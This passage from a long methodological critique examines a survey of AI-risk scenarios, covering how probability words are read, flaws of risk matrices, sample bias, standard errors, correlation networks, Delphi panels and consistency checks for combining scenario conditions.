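*Normalising* the ratings means dividing each one by their total so that the results add up to 1. For the timeline, this gives 0.66 / 1.51 = 0.44 for 20 to 40 years, 0.28 for over 40 years and 0.28 for under 20 years. There are several reasons not to use these results as probabilities.

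Dividing by the total assumes that respondents overstated every condition in the same proportion. They might instead have overstated every condition by the same amount, in which case the correction is to subtract 0.17 from each rating. This also makes the total 1, and gives 0.49, 0.26 and 0.25. The data give no reason to prefer either method.

Normalising also assigns zero probability to nobody ever building HLMI, an outcome the three bands leave out. The result depends on how the researchers split the conditions. The normalised figure for a fast transition is 0.45 / 1.88 = 0.24, but it would have been 0.45 / 1.33 = 0.34 if the list had contained a single moderate condition, also rated 0.55. Dividing each person's ratings by that person's own total before averaging could produce different numbers, but the published averages aren't enough to do that calculation.

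A survey can avoid most of this by having respondents divide 100 percent among the conditions from the start. Researchers cannot calculate that division later from separate ratings of each condition.

### How people read probability words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates at the CIA, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

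Organisations have since tried to fix the meanings of such words by decree. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, defines seven levels of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a list of its own. The definitions agree on the order of the words but not on the numbers:

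| Word | MITRE | *Scenario Mapping* | ICD 203 | IPCC report of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 91–100% | 80–95% | 80–95% | Over 90% |
| Likely | 61–90% | 60–80% | 55–80% | Over 66% |
| Even chance | 41–60% | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 11–40% | 20–40% | 20–45% | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–20% | Under 10% |

ICD 203 has two more levels, "almost no chance" for 1 to 5 percent and "almost certain" for 95 to 99 percent. The lower one would have been useful in a survey about possible catastrophes. On MITRE's scale, an expert who gives a fast takeoff one chance in ten and one who gives it one chance in a thousand both answer "highly unlikely", although a government would probably treat these two opinions very differently.

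Defining likelihood terms does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por had 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probability each sentence conveyed. The volunteers' estimates were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely, and "very unlikely" something more likely, than the IPCC meant. Budescu and other colleagues found the same tendency in a larger study in 2014, with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on a management blog, notes that readers in the earlier study still understood the terms very differently when they had specific guidelines.

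The position of a definition makes a large difference to how people interpret a probability word. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the words of ICD 203 online with 924 people. Without a guide, participants' interpretations matched the official range 32 percent of the time on average. This rose to 66 percent when the range stood in brackets right after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Putting the ranges in a table that readers had to open, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help substantially. The AI survey form was closer to these two formats, because it separated the percentages from the words that respondents chose.

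People in these experiments read probability words, while the AI experts chose them, so the percentages don't carry over directly. In both cases, though, people attach different numbers to the same word. Two experts who both put the chance at 70 percent might pick "somewhat likely" and "highly likely". Scored at the midpoints, those ratings differ by 0.20, more than the published difference of 0.12 between fast takeoff (0.45) and slow takeoff (0.33).

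This confusion about words distorts the level of the ratings more than their order. An expert who uses "highly likely" generously will probably do so for every condition, which raises all of that person's ratings without necessarily changing their order. Even if experts interpret the words quite differently, their ratings can still show that they found multipolar diffusion more plausible than centralised diffusion, but not that they gave multipolar diffusion a 66 percent chance.

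### The case against risk matrices

MITRE's scale comes from risk matrices, which use colours or scores to show how serious each combination of likelihood and impact is. The risk analyst Anthony Cox published the best-known criticism of them in 2008. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often end up in the same cell, as with the one-in-ten and one-in-a-thousand takeoffs above. Cox calls this range compression, and Eight to Late points out that it affects any scoring method that uses ranges.

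A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. This problem is worst when probability and impact are negatively correlated, so that likelier hazards tend to be less serious. Another post by Eight to Late (2009) explains that a random ranking is then better than the matrix, and that such correlations are quite common in practice.

Suppose, for example, that probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and that each counts as low below 0.5 and high above it. A hazard is rated "low" if both are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" if they differ. Suppose also that the probability and loss of each hazard add up to 0.6. A hazard with a probability of 0.55 and a loss of 0.05 is then "medium", with an expected loss of 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275. A hazard with 0.3 for both is "low", but its expected loss is 0.09. In this set, every "medium" hazard has an expected loss below 0.05 and every "low" hazard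 has one above it. Someone who used the matrix to choose the worse of a "medium" and a "low" hazard would therefore be wrong every time, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time.

A reasonable minimum requirement for a risk matrix is what Cox called weak consistency, which means that every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one. The small matrix meets this requirement, because two values above 0.5 always have a product above 0.25 and two values below 0.5 always have a product below 0.25. Its "high" and "low" ratings are therefore reliable relative to each other, but its "medium" rating is misleading.

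The ranking of risks also depends on how the analyst combines the two scores. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that codes likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, and he notes that the army gives no reason for the codes. Each score in the matrix is 0.4 times the likelihood plus 0.6 times the consequence. A catastrophic event that almost never happens scores 2.8, and a negligible event that is almost certain scores 2.6. With equal weights, the scores would be 2.5 and 3.0, so the negligible event would rank higher.

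Defenders of risk matrices have some good arguments. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which goes on to criticise matrices, reports that people value them because they are simple, use colours that everyone understands and seem to have worked for decades. People recommend them especially where data are scarce. *Risk management*, from the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT, describes a review that narrowed 527 papers down to 30 that promote matrices as best practice and work through an example. The reviewers think that some of the matrices' flaws can be corrected, while others seem more problematic.

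Talbot (2018), a practitioner who replied to Cox, blames much of the problem on badly described risks. "Compromise of sensitive information", for example, could mean espionage by a foreign service or a briefcase stolen from a car, which differ in both likelihood and consequences. People can't agree on a rating because they are picturing different events. Talbot's advice would have improved the AI survey, where "misuse" covers everything from disinformation to cyber-attacks. But better descriptions answer only part of Cox's criticism, because they don't fix range compression or arbitrary weights.

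Scarce data is a stronger argument for verbal scales in AI than in most subjects. Wall wants experts to help build quantitative models instead of filling in matrices. In his example of earthquake damage, geologists can estimate how often earthquakes happen and how strong they are, engineers can estimate the damage, and a simulation can combine the two. Nobody has a record of past AI takeoffs to base similar estimates on. But an expert who can honestly choose "61 to 90 percent" from a list has already made a numerical judgement, and could have written down a number or a range instead. When data is scarce, the ranges should be wide, and there is little reason to replace them with words and then turn the words back into numbers.

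Some of these objections apply only weakly to Kilian and colleagues, who did not sort conditions into coloured cells and kept likelihood and impact as separate averages. The ten published ratings also do not show the negative correlation that makes a matrix worse than chance. The correlation between likelihood and impact is about 0.12, but its sign depends on a single condition: without slow takeoff, it falls to about −0.27. The study may well have centring bias, another flaw listed in the petroleum review. According to Eight to Late, the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard found that 75 percent of answers on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4. All ten likelihood averages in the AI study are between 0.33 and 0.66, though disagreement among the experts could produce the same pattern.

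The remaining objections apply again when someone uses the published table to rank risks. Multiplying likelihood by impact puts fast takeoff first, with 0.45 × 0.88 = 0.396, barely ahead of HLMI in 20 to 40 years, with 0.66 × 0.59 = 0.389. But an impact of 0 on this scale does not mean no impact. If "no effect" is at 0.5 and the analyst measures impact from there, the products become 0.45 × 0.38 = 0.171 and 0.66 × 0.09 = 0.059, which makes the risk from fast takeoff almost three times as large as the other.

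## Who answers, and what averaging their answers does

The likelihood averages come from 79 completed surveys and the impact averages from only 42. Morphological analysis usually uses a small group. Kilian and colleagues thought that suited established problems with plenty of experts, but not a subject as disputed as advanced AI, so they recruited widely.

The survey's organisers listed universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, and organisations that study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They looked for published machine-learning researchers and risk analysts who work on AI. They also recruited at conferences, including one at Stanford University in 2022, and on forums about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

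As a graduate student, Kilian posted a call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI risk. He also posted a *Request for Assistance* on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which counts AI risk among its main causes. The researchers don't report how many people they invited, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

The *AI Alternative Futures* survey was anonymous to encourage participation. This probably helped people at AI companies and government agencies to answer frankly, but it also means nobody can check who responded or whether anyone answered twice. Respondents who used the worksheet version saved their copies in a shared online folder and were asked not to overwrite other people's files, so later respondents could apparently open earlier answers.

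The survey also asked about expertise, so that the researchers could tell experts from enthusiasts. On the worksheet, people rated their own familiarity with long-term risk, AI safety, AI governance and existential risk, from "unfamiliar" to "very familiar". These ratings may not separate the two groups, since a keen forum reader could choose "very familiar" for all four topics and a professor of machine learning with no interest in existential risk could not. Kilian and colleagues published a single average for everybody, so readers can't tell whether the experts and the enthusiasts disagreed.

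### Who chose to take part

People who volunteer for a survey often differ from those who ignore it, which is called self-selection. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction has little reason to rate 46 conditions about it. Kilian also told readers that the conditions shouldn't be too unclear to anyone with "a concrete understanding and set of beliefs" about AI, which favours people whose views are already settled. This probably raised the ratings for dangers. Power-seeking by AI systems averaged 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact, and many respondents probably took part because they already worried about such dangers.

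Self-selection makes the low rating for fast takeoff more believable. The theory of a sudden takeoff owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, so recruiting there should have raised the rating, if it had any effect. Fast takeoff still averaged only 0.45, below both moderate conditions. Kilian and colleagues also say belief in fast takeoff has declined since earlier surveys, but different people answered those surveys, so the decline could come from a change in who was asked.

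The researchers acknowledge a "strong Western bias" among their respondents and expect it to affect the scenarios. The bias matters most for the question of which region will develop HLMI first, where the United States and Western Europe scored above 0.60 and Asia-Pacific no more than 0.50. Respondents in Beijing might well have rated Asia-Pacific above both.

### Two averages from different groups

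Kilian and colleagues think fewer people rated impact because those questions called for speculation and value judgements, and feedback from respondents supported this. They add that such "what if" reasoning comes more easily to people in policy, government and long-range risk analysis than to scientists.

The survey's design could also explain much of the gap. Kilian offered separate short versions for likelihood and impact, told people that he had no preference between them, and made every question optional. The total number of participants could be from 79 to 121, depending on how many people completed both parts. Some conditions may also have fewer than 79 or 42 ratings.

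If the researchers are right about who found the impact questions easy, the average likelihood and impact ratings describe different groups. Suppose policy analysts rate the likelihood of a fast takeoff at 0.60 and scientists rate it at 0.30. With 40 analysts and 39 scientists, the average is 0.45. Now suppose only 32 of the analysts and 10 of the scientists rate impact. This smaller group's average for likelihood would be 0.53, but the published table would show its impact rating next to the larger group's 0.45. A chart of impact against likelihood would place fast takeoff at a point that represents neither group.

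The researchers could avoid this by using only answers from people who answered both parts. But they can't match two anonymous forms unless a code links them.

### What a mean hides

Three panels of ten people can have the same average answer, 0.50, even if their individual answers are distributed differently. In the table, the five possible answers run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The *standard deviation* measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average.

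| Panel | Highly unlikely | Somewhat unlikely | Even chance | Somewhat likely | Highly likely | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Spread out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Split | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the split panel, nobody considers the question a toss-up, and one half must be badly wrong. Asking both halves for their reasons would be worthwhile, because they may know different things or understand the question differently.

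*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 European experts on AI policy to rate how important various features were for keeping the European Union's AI law up to date, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). A definition of AI that favours no particular technology and an approach based on levels of risk both averaged 3.61, but ratings of the definition were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.38 compared with 0.98. Six people gave the definition a 5 and two gave it a 1, while three gave the risk-based approach a 5 and nobody gave it a 1.

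### How precise the averages are

The *standard error* of an average estimates how much the average would typically vary between random samples of the same size. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents.

Kilian and colleagues don't give standard deviations in their table of averages, so a reader has to assume one. A reasonable choice is 0.25, one step on the five-step scale. In the European survey, the standard deviations for the eight probability questions average 1.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is also about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

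The standard error is 0.25 / √79 = 0.028 with 79 respondents and 0.25 / √42 = 0.039 with 42. The usual 95 percent range is about two standard errors on either side of the average, so an average likelihood of 0.45 could easily have been 0.40 or 0.50 with a different sample.

The average likelihood was 0.43 for HLMI after more than 40 years and 0.42 for HLMI within 20 years. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.25 × √(2/79) = 0.040 if people's ratings of the two conditions are unrelated. It is larger if people who rate one condition high tend to rate the other low, as seems likely here. The difference of 0.01 is at most a quarter of the standard error, which is too small to rank the two conditions. The middle band leads the late band by 0.23, or nearly six standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fast takeoff leads slow takeoff by 0.12,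 which is three standard errors, or somewhat fewer if people who expect one tend to rule out the other.

These calculations assume a random sample of people who judge independently. Neither assumption holds for volunteers who read the same forums, because an argument that misleads one of them may mislead many. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two respondents, then *n* respondents are worth only

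*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 reduces 79 respondents to about nine, which raises the standard error from 0.028 to 0.083. With the same ρ, a thousand respondents would be worth just under ten. If the shared error is a fondness for one theory of AI, it can also change the order of the conditions.

Researchers can make such averages much more useful by publishing how many people chose each answer. Readers can use the counts to calculate the median and standard deviation, or to code the answers differently. The AI survey asked two questions about each of 46 conditions, with five possible answers to each question, so it would need 460 counts, which would fit in a short appendix. Researchers should also report how many people they invited and give separate results for experts and enthusiasts. Ojanen and colleagues come close to this standard. They report the number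 of invitations, the percentage who chose each answer to most questions, and the median, mean and spread.

### Correlations between ratings

Kilian and colleagues next examined which ratings rose and fell together. They averaged the conditions within each dimension and calculated correlations between the dimensions. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. These were among the strongest:

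| Dimensions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Dominant risk and technical safety risk | 0.994 |
| Race dynamics and actor | 0.993 |
| Timeline and actor | 0.993 |
| Race dynamics and AI safety | 0.991 |
| Dominant risk and governance | −0.76 |
| Accelerant and international governance | −0.90 |

Such correlations measure how experts' ratings vary together, not how events do, although the researchers interpret them as signs that a change in one part of the world could influence another. For example, power-seeking and inner misalignment can't both be the single most dangerous problem, but a respondent who worries about AI in general may rate both highly, and a less worried one may rate both low. The ratings would then be positively correlated even though the two outcomes exclude each other.

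Averaging likelihood ratings within a dimension causes a further problem. If the three conditions under "Timeline" were mutually exclusive and covered every case, every consistent respondent's average would be one third, and in a dimension with four such conditions it would be one quarter. These averages wouldn't vary between respondents, so they couldn't correlate with anything.

| Respondent | Under 20 years | 20 to 40 years | Over 40 years | Average |
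|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects HLMI soon | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Expects HLMI late | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Expects HLMI soon, rates everything generously | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The two people who hold opposite beliefs have the same average, while the two who agree have different averages. Averaging removes the opinion the researchers wanted to measure and keeps mainly how each respondent tends to use the scale. Because the conditions have gaps and overlaps, the average can still reflect some real opinions, such as doubt that anyone will ever build HLMI. But a person who rates generously on one dimension will probably do so on all of them, and this alone makes the dimensions correlate.

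Differences in people's general generosity probably aren't enough to produce a correlation of 0.994. Suppose generosity varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each rating varies by another 0.25 for unrelated reasons. Averaging three ratings reduces the unrelated part to 0.25 / √3 = 0.144. The correlation between two dimensions is then 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.144²) = 0.32. Individuals' answers are rarely consistent enough to produce correlations of 0.99.

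One possible explanation is that the researchers grouped the answers before calculating the correlations. Their chart of impact and likelihood shows responses "averaged into bins of 10", but they don't state whether they calculated the correlations from such bins. If they put people into bins at random, the expected correlation would still be 0.32, because averaging reduces differences in generosity and unrelated variation equally. If they first sorted people from least to most generous, the unrelated variation would mostly cancel within each bin while the differences in generosity remained, raising the correlation to about 0.8. If they sorted each dimension's scores separately before grouping them, almost any two dimensions would correlate near 1, since both lists would run from low to high.

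Binning also leaves very few data points. The 79 likelihood surveys fill seven bins of ten people, with nine people left over, and the 42 impact surveys fill four. With four points from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so there is a one in ten chance of a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9. Fourteen dimensions form 91 pairs, so about nine pairs would have correlations that strong even if the dimensions were unrelated.

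Kilian and colleagues don't specify whether the highest correlations are for likelihood or impact. Impact ratings have no fixed total, so a person's average can reflect a real opinion, such as how dangerous they consider AI overall. To test whether the correlations come from how people use the scale, the researchers could subtract each person's overall average from their ratings and recalculate the correlations. Any that remained strong would be more interesting.

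### The network and its two communities

The researchers then drew a network, with conditions as points and a line between any two whose ratings had a correlation above 0.6. An algorithm divided the points into communities. It starts with every point by itself and keeps merging the groups whose merger most increases *modularity*, which measures how many more lines fall inside groups than would do so at random. It found two communities, and these are some of their members:

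| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and timing | Fast takeoff, moderate takeoff, under 20 years | Over 40 years |
| Diffusion | Centralised | Multipolar, decentralised |
| Politics | Arms race, weak governance | Cooperation, moderate governance, strong governance |
| Actor | Company or research institution, individual | Coalition of states, one country |
| Region | Asia-Pacific | United States and Western Europe |

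Kilian and colleagues describe the first community as leaning toward fast, centralised outcomes and the second toward slower or more distributed ones. But fast and moderate takeoff are in the same community, although a single transition can't be both. So are moderate and strong international governance. If the lines showed which events tend to happen together, these alternatives should be far apart.

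The communities look more like a list of what worries the respondents and a list of what reassures them. The regions support this reading, since a mostly Western group of respondents placed development in Asia alongside arms races and weak governance, and development in the West alongside cooperation and strong governance. That could reflect a considered view of geopolitics, but it could also reflect people's tendency to trust their own side more.

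Four conditions connected the communities: system failures, misaligned goals, inner misalignment and HLMI in 20 to 40 years. They had high *betweenness centrality*, meaning that many of the shortest paths between other conditions in the network ran through them. The researchers attribute this to the importance of technical risk and to the strong belief in that timeline. Because the network is built from opinions, high centrality means only that the ratings of these conditions correlate with ratings in both communities, which gives a government no reason to think that work on misaligned goals would affect the other conditions.

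The researchers also counted *cliques*, sets of points that all have lines to one another. They report 14 cliques and 18 maximal cliques, which are cliques that can't be enlarged by adding another point. These counts can't both be right, because every maximal clique is also a clique. Each community in their table has 18 members, so they may have mistaken the group size for a count. They call 14 cliques unsurprising in a model with 14 dimensions, but a dimension is a set of alternatives, so there is no reason for the two numbers to match.

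### What a Delphi panel adds

A Delphi survey lets experts explain and reconsider their answers. Ojanen and colleagues used a variant called a Policy Delphi, which is meant to map disagreements rather than reach consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts on digital policy, and 22 answered the first questionnaire. The second round, in May and June, received 19 answers. In total 29 people took part, but only 12 answered both rounds.

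Every question had space for comments, which the researchers used to improve the survey. When respondents complained that they couldn't rank issues they considered equally important, the researchers replaced rankings with ratings in the second round. The comments and answers also showed that people had understood one question in different ways, so the researchers left it out of their results. Kilian's survey would have benefited from a second round like this. He told a reader on LessWrong that he had received "a ton of feedback" and was learning what not to do with surveys. *Scenario Mapping*, the undated version of his questionnaire, mentions a second iteration with domain experts, but the published study reports only one survey.

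The European questionnaire also asked experts to rate probability and desirability separately. They rated strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade at 2.91 out of 5 for probability and 4.38 for desirability. Separate ratings make wishful thinking easier to spot than a single question about impact does.

But the study lacked much of what defines a Delphi. The researchers referred to general findings from the first round without showing the full results, and they didn't ask anyone to revise earlier answers. They also added new participants in the second round to get a wider range of views. This design suited their aim, but it can't show whether the experts would have changed their minds after seeing what others thought. The panel also included few people from industry, with two in the first round and one in the second. Four in five respondents opposed continued reliance on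 industry self-regulation, and the researchers acknowledge that the panel's make-up may have affected such results.

In a full Delphi, experts drop out between rounds, and those who stay may move toward the group because they dislike standing apart. The answers then have a smaller standard deviation, which looks like greater precision, even if the average is no closer to the truth.

### Panels of simulated experts

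*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) replaced human experts with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to simulate a panel on the future of generative AI, giving each simulated expert a randomly chosen nationality, education and field of experience. Another copy of the model summarised the answers and wrote new questions over five rounds. The researchers ran the study three times for each combination of 5 or 15 experts and 5 or 15 questions.

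Simulated experts don't get tired or drop out. The researchers can also repeat the whole study under identical conditions, which nobody can do with people, because taking part changes what they think. Comparing the runs shows which results depend on chance. Geopolitical tension and collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic inequality in 11 and sustainability in only three.

Results that recur, however, may simply reflect what this model tends to write. All the experts were the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared most of its errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, for example, 15 of them are worth about 1.2 independent experts by the formula above. The researchers suggest mixing several models, which should help to the extent that their mistakes differ.

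The model's training data ended in October 2023, more than a year before the researchers ran the study in February 2025. They propose letting the simulated experts look up recent sources, which would fix that problem but not the shared bias. The answers were also mostly positive about AI, and existential risk didn't come up in any of the 12 runs. The researchers attribute the positive tone partly to the constructive wording of their questions. Respondents recruited on LessWrong would probably have brought up existential risk in the first round.

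## Combining conditions: consistency checks and joint likelihood

Respondents in the AI survey rated one condition at a time, so the researchers had to decide which conditions could occur together and how to score the combinations. The *cross-consistency assessment* (CCA) in general morphological analysis is meant for the first task. Analysts reject pairs of conditions that cannot coexist, along with every configuration that contains such a pair.

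Suppose analysts combine three dimensions with two conditions each: capability (low or AGI), transition (slow or fast) and timeline to HLMI (under 20 years or over 40). This gives twelve pairs of conditions from different dimensions, and eight configurations. The analysts reject low capability with a fast transition, because AI that stays about as capable as today's cannot become a superintelligence within days. They also reject a slow transition with HLMI in under 20 years, because "slow" means powerful AI takes decades or longer.

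| Capability | Transition | Timeline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow | Under 20 years | Out (slow and early) |
| Low | Slow | Over 40 years | Stays |
| Low | Fast | Under 20 years | Out (low and fast) |
| Low | Fast | Over 40 years | Out (low and fast) |
| AGI | Slow | Under 20 years | Out (slow and early) |
| AGI | Slow | Over 40 years | Stays |
| AGI | Fast | Under 20 years | Stays |
| AGI | Fast | Over 40 years | Stays |

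Rejecting two pairs out of twelve removes half of the configurations. It also rules out low capability with an early date, a pair the analysts never considered, because low capability now requires a slow transition and a slow transition requires the late date.

### Reasons for rejecting a pair

Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of reasons for rejecting a pair of conditions. Some pairs are contradictions in terms. In the Swedish bomb shelter model, for example, building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with known facts. A Japanese study of disaster planning paired types of hazard with ways of reducing risk, and nobody can yet prevent an earthquake, although better buildings can reduce the damage. Analysts may also reject a pair because they find it unacceptable or bad practice, but Ritchey asks them to make such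 value judgements carefully and label them clearly. These judgements would do harm in a study of AI risk, because a ministry that rejected fast takeoff with weak governance as unacceptable would exclude a scenario it needs to prepare for.

Ritchey also tells analysts to reject a pair only if its two conditions conflict directly. Suppose a group thinks that an arms race rules out open access to AI, and that an individual could develop HLMI first only with open access. An arms race then rules out an individual developer, but only because of the assumptions about access. If the group also rejects that pair and later decides that open access could survive an arms race, the extra rejection will still remove configurations the group no longer objects to.

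A cross-consistency assessment (CCA) checks conditions in pairs, so it can miss contradictions that only arise among three or more. For example, a government with a budget of 2 billion can afford any two of three programmes that cost 1 billion each, but not all three. Every pair passes the check, so the combination of all three passes too. Analysts therefore still have to read the surviving configurations.

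### A consistency check with scores

In their study of human technology in a thousand years, Haqq-Misra and colleagues scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to draft short arguments for and against each pair, then reviewed the arguments and decided the scores themselves. They write that the model saved a lot of time but made some mistakes.

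They ran the check on two matrices, one for human institutions and one for technology:

| | Institutions | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score kept | 2 | 3 |
| Pairs rejected | 8 of 20 | 50 of 113 |
| Configurations before | 16 | 360 |
| Configurations after | 3 | 11 |
| Share removed | 81% | 97% |

The cut-off was stricter for technology and excluded pairs with moderate consistency. The researchers also mention that a shorter list would make the later analysis easier. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the number of futures kept partly reflects how many the team wanted to work with.

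Both checks kept the combination that describes the Earth today. This is a useful minimum test, because the existing world cannot be inconsistent. The check on institutions also removed every combination in which nobody rules, so one of the four political conditions disappeared from the study.

Rejecting a few pairs has such a large effect because a configuration must pass the check on every pair it contains. Each configuration contains ten pairs in the technology matrix, which has five dimensions, and 91 in the AI matrix, which has fourteen. If analysts rejected one in ten of the AI matrix's pairs at random, a configuration would pass with probability 0.9⁹¹, or about 0.00007, and only about 1,000 of the 15 million configurations would remain on average. In practice, rejections tend to involve the same few conditions, so more configurations remain. The technology matrix kept eleven, whereas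 random rejections at the same rate would have left about one. According to Ritchey, a CCA can shrink a typical matrix by 90 or even 99 percent.

### What the AI study removed

Kilian and colleagues report much less about their consistency check. They give the number of pairs that remained, 1,120, but no consistency scores or list of rejected pairs. Their only example of an inconsistent pair is a condition paired with itself in the matrix.

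Judging by the published total, the researchers seem to have dropped only pairs of conditions within the same dimension, such as slow and fast transition. With the extra dimension about superintelligence, the matrix has 1,119 pairs across dimensions. The 47 conditions mentioned in the text can't produce the published total, because they allow only 1,081 pairs of any kind.

This is an inference from arithmetic, and another explanation is possible. The matrix lists the conditions along both axes, so each pair occupies two cells. If the researchers counted cells, their 1,120 would be 560 pairs, and they would have rejected about half of the 1,119. But the count would be this close to 1,119 only if they had rejected almost exactly half, which seems an unlikely coincidence.

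A stricter CCA would have deleted the five million configurations in which misuse is the dominant risk, because they contain a contradiction. The definition of this condition begins with the statement that alignment is under control. But every configuration must also include one of the three conditions under "Technical safety risk", and each of those describes an unsolved alignment problem.

That result would have been absurd, since misuse is a familiar danger of AI. But it would have shown the researchers that their list has no condition for technical problems that developers have mostly solved, and they could have added one before sending out the survey.

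When Kilian recruited respondents, he planned to rank the consistency of each pair of conditions. He gave a fast takeoff triggered by a new insight as an example of a probable combination. The paper instead uses correlations between ratings to study how conditions relate, but these can't replace a judgement about whether two conditions are compatible.

### Averaging two likelihoods

Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two conditions' ratings. In their example, AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a moderate controlled transition, which they also call a "competitive takeoff", has a likelihood of 0.55, so the pair gets (0.51 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.53. They averaged the impact ratings of 0.74 and 0.50 in the same way and reported 0.6.

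If the two ratings were probabilities, 0.53 could not be the probability that both conditions occur. AGI and a competitive takeoff cannot occur together more often than AGI occurs at all, so the joint probability is at most 0.51. It also has a minimum. The two probabilities add up to 1.06, so the events must overlap by at least 0.06. In general, for two events with probabilities *p* and *q*,

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

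The true value within this range depends on how the two events are related:

| Relationship | Both | Only AGI | Only competitive takeoff | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Independent | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| As much overlap as possible | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Every row is consistent with the two original ratings, so the ratings can't determine which row is right. The average of two unequal ratings is always larger than the smaller one, so it is too high to be a joint probability. If the ratings are equal, the average is correct only if the two events always occur together.

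In the published ratings, slow transition has a likelihood of 0.33 and HLMI in under 20 years has 0.42, so the pair averages 0.375. By definition, the two can hardly occur together, yet the pair scores higher than slow transition alone. If the consistency check removed only pairs from the same dimension, this pair was included in the clustering.

Averaging also leaves out relationships that the researchers found between conditions. They report a strong negative correlation between ratings of fast takeoff and of HLMI after more than 40 years, which suggests that few respondents expected both. Averaging still gives this pair (0.45 + 0.43) / 2 = 0.44, slightly more than the 0.435 for a fast takeoff with HLMI in under 20 years.

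The gap between the average probability of a scenario's conditions and their joint probability grows with the number of conditions. Suppose a scenario takes one condition from each of the fourteen dimensions, and each has a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, but if the conditions are independent, the probability of all fourteen is 0.5¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384.

The conditions in a well-written scenario are supposed to support one another, so independence is a poor assumption. If 14 conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.5¹⁴, or about 0.00006. If the first has a probability of 0.5 and each of the others has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the scenario has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9¹³, or about 0.13, which is roughly 2,000 times as high. Each condition could still have a probability of 0.5 by itself in the second case.

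### The average as a sorting index

Kilian and colleagues can reply that they needed only an index for sorting pairs into groups. They didn't ask respondents for probabilities, and they don't claim that AGI with a competitive takeoff has a 53 percent chance. Kilian also noted during recruitment that other calculations, such as conditional probabilities, could replace the average.

Joint probabilities could also mislead readers. With 15 million configurations, the average probability of a configuration is below one in ten million, even if the list covers every possible future. Readers might dismiss a scenario with such a low probability, although every alternative described in the same detail would look just as unlikely.

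Sorting pairs by the average of their two ratings gives nearly the same order as sorting them by the product. The product of two numbers equals the square of their average minus the square of half the gap between them. Among the likelihoods the paper gives as exact figures, the largest gap between two dimensions is 0.41, between misaligned goals (0.74) and a slow transition (0.33), so the subtracted term is at most about 0.042. Averaging and multiplying can therefore disagree about the order of two such pairs only if their averages are within about 0.04 of each other.

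The average and the product of two ratings can rank pairs of conditions differently. Multipolar diffusion with a slow transition has a higher average than decentralised diffusion with a fast transition (0.495 to 0.47) but a lower product (0.218 to 0.221). Survey averages are too imprecise for such a small difference between the products to matter.

Averaging the ratings instead of multiplying them therefore makes little difference for sorting. A more serious problem is that both calculations use only the two separate ratings, so a contradictory pair scores the same as a natural combination with the same ratings. An index built this way can sort pairs by the average plausibility of their parts, but it can't identify which conditions fit together, as building a scenario requires.

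Averages are also misleading scores for scenarios with more conditions. Two conditions rated 0.3 average 0.3, and adding a third rated 0.9 raises the score to 0.5, although adding a condition can never make a scenario more likely. Using the lowest rating as the score would avoid this without extra questions. AGI with a competitive takeoff would then score 0.51, the highest joint probability the ratings allow. But a slow transition with early HLMI would still score 0.33, so a consistency check would still be needed.

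### Asking for conditional probabilities

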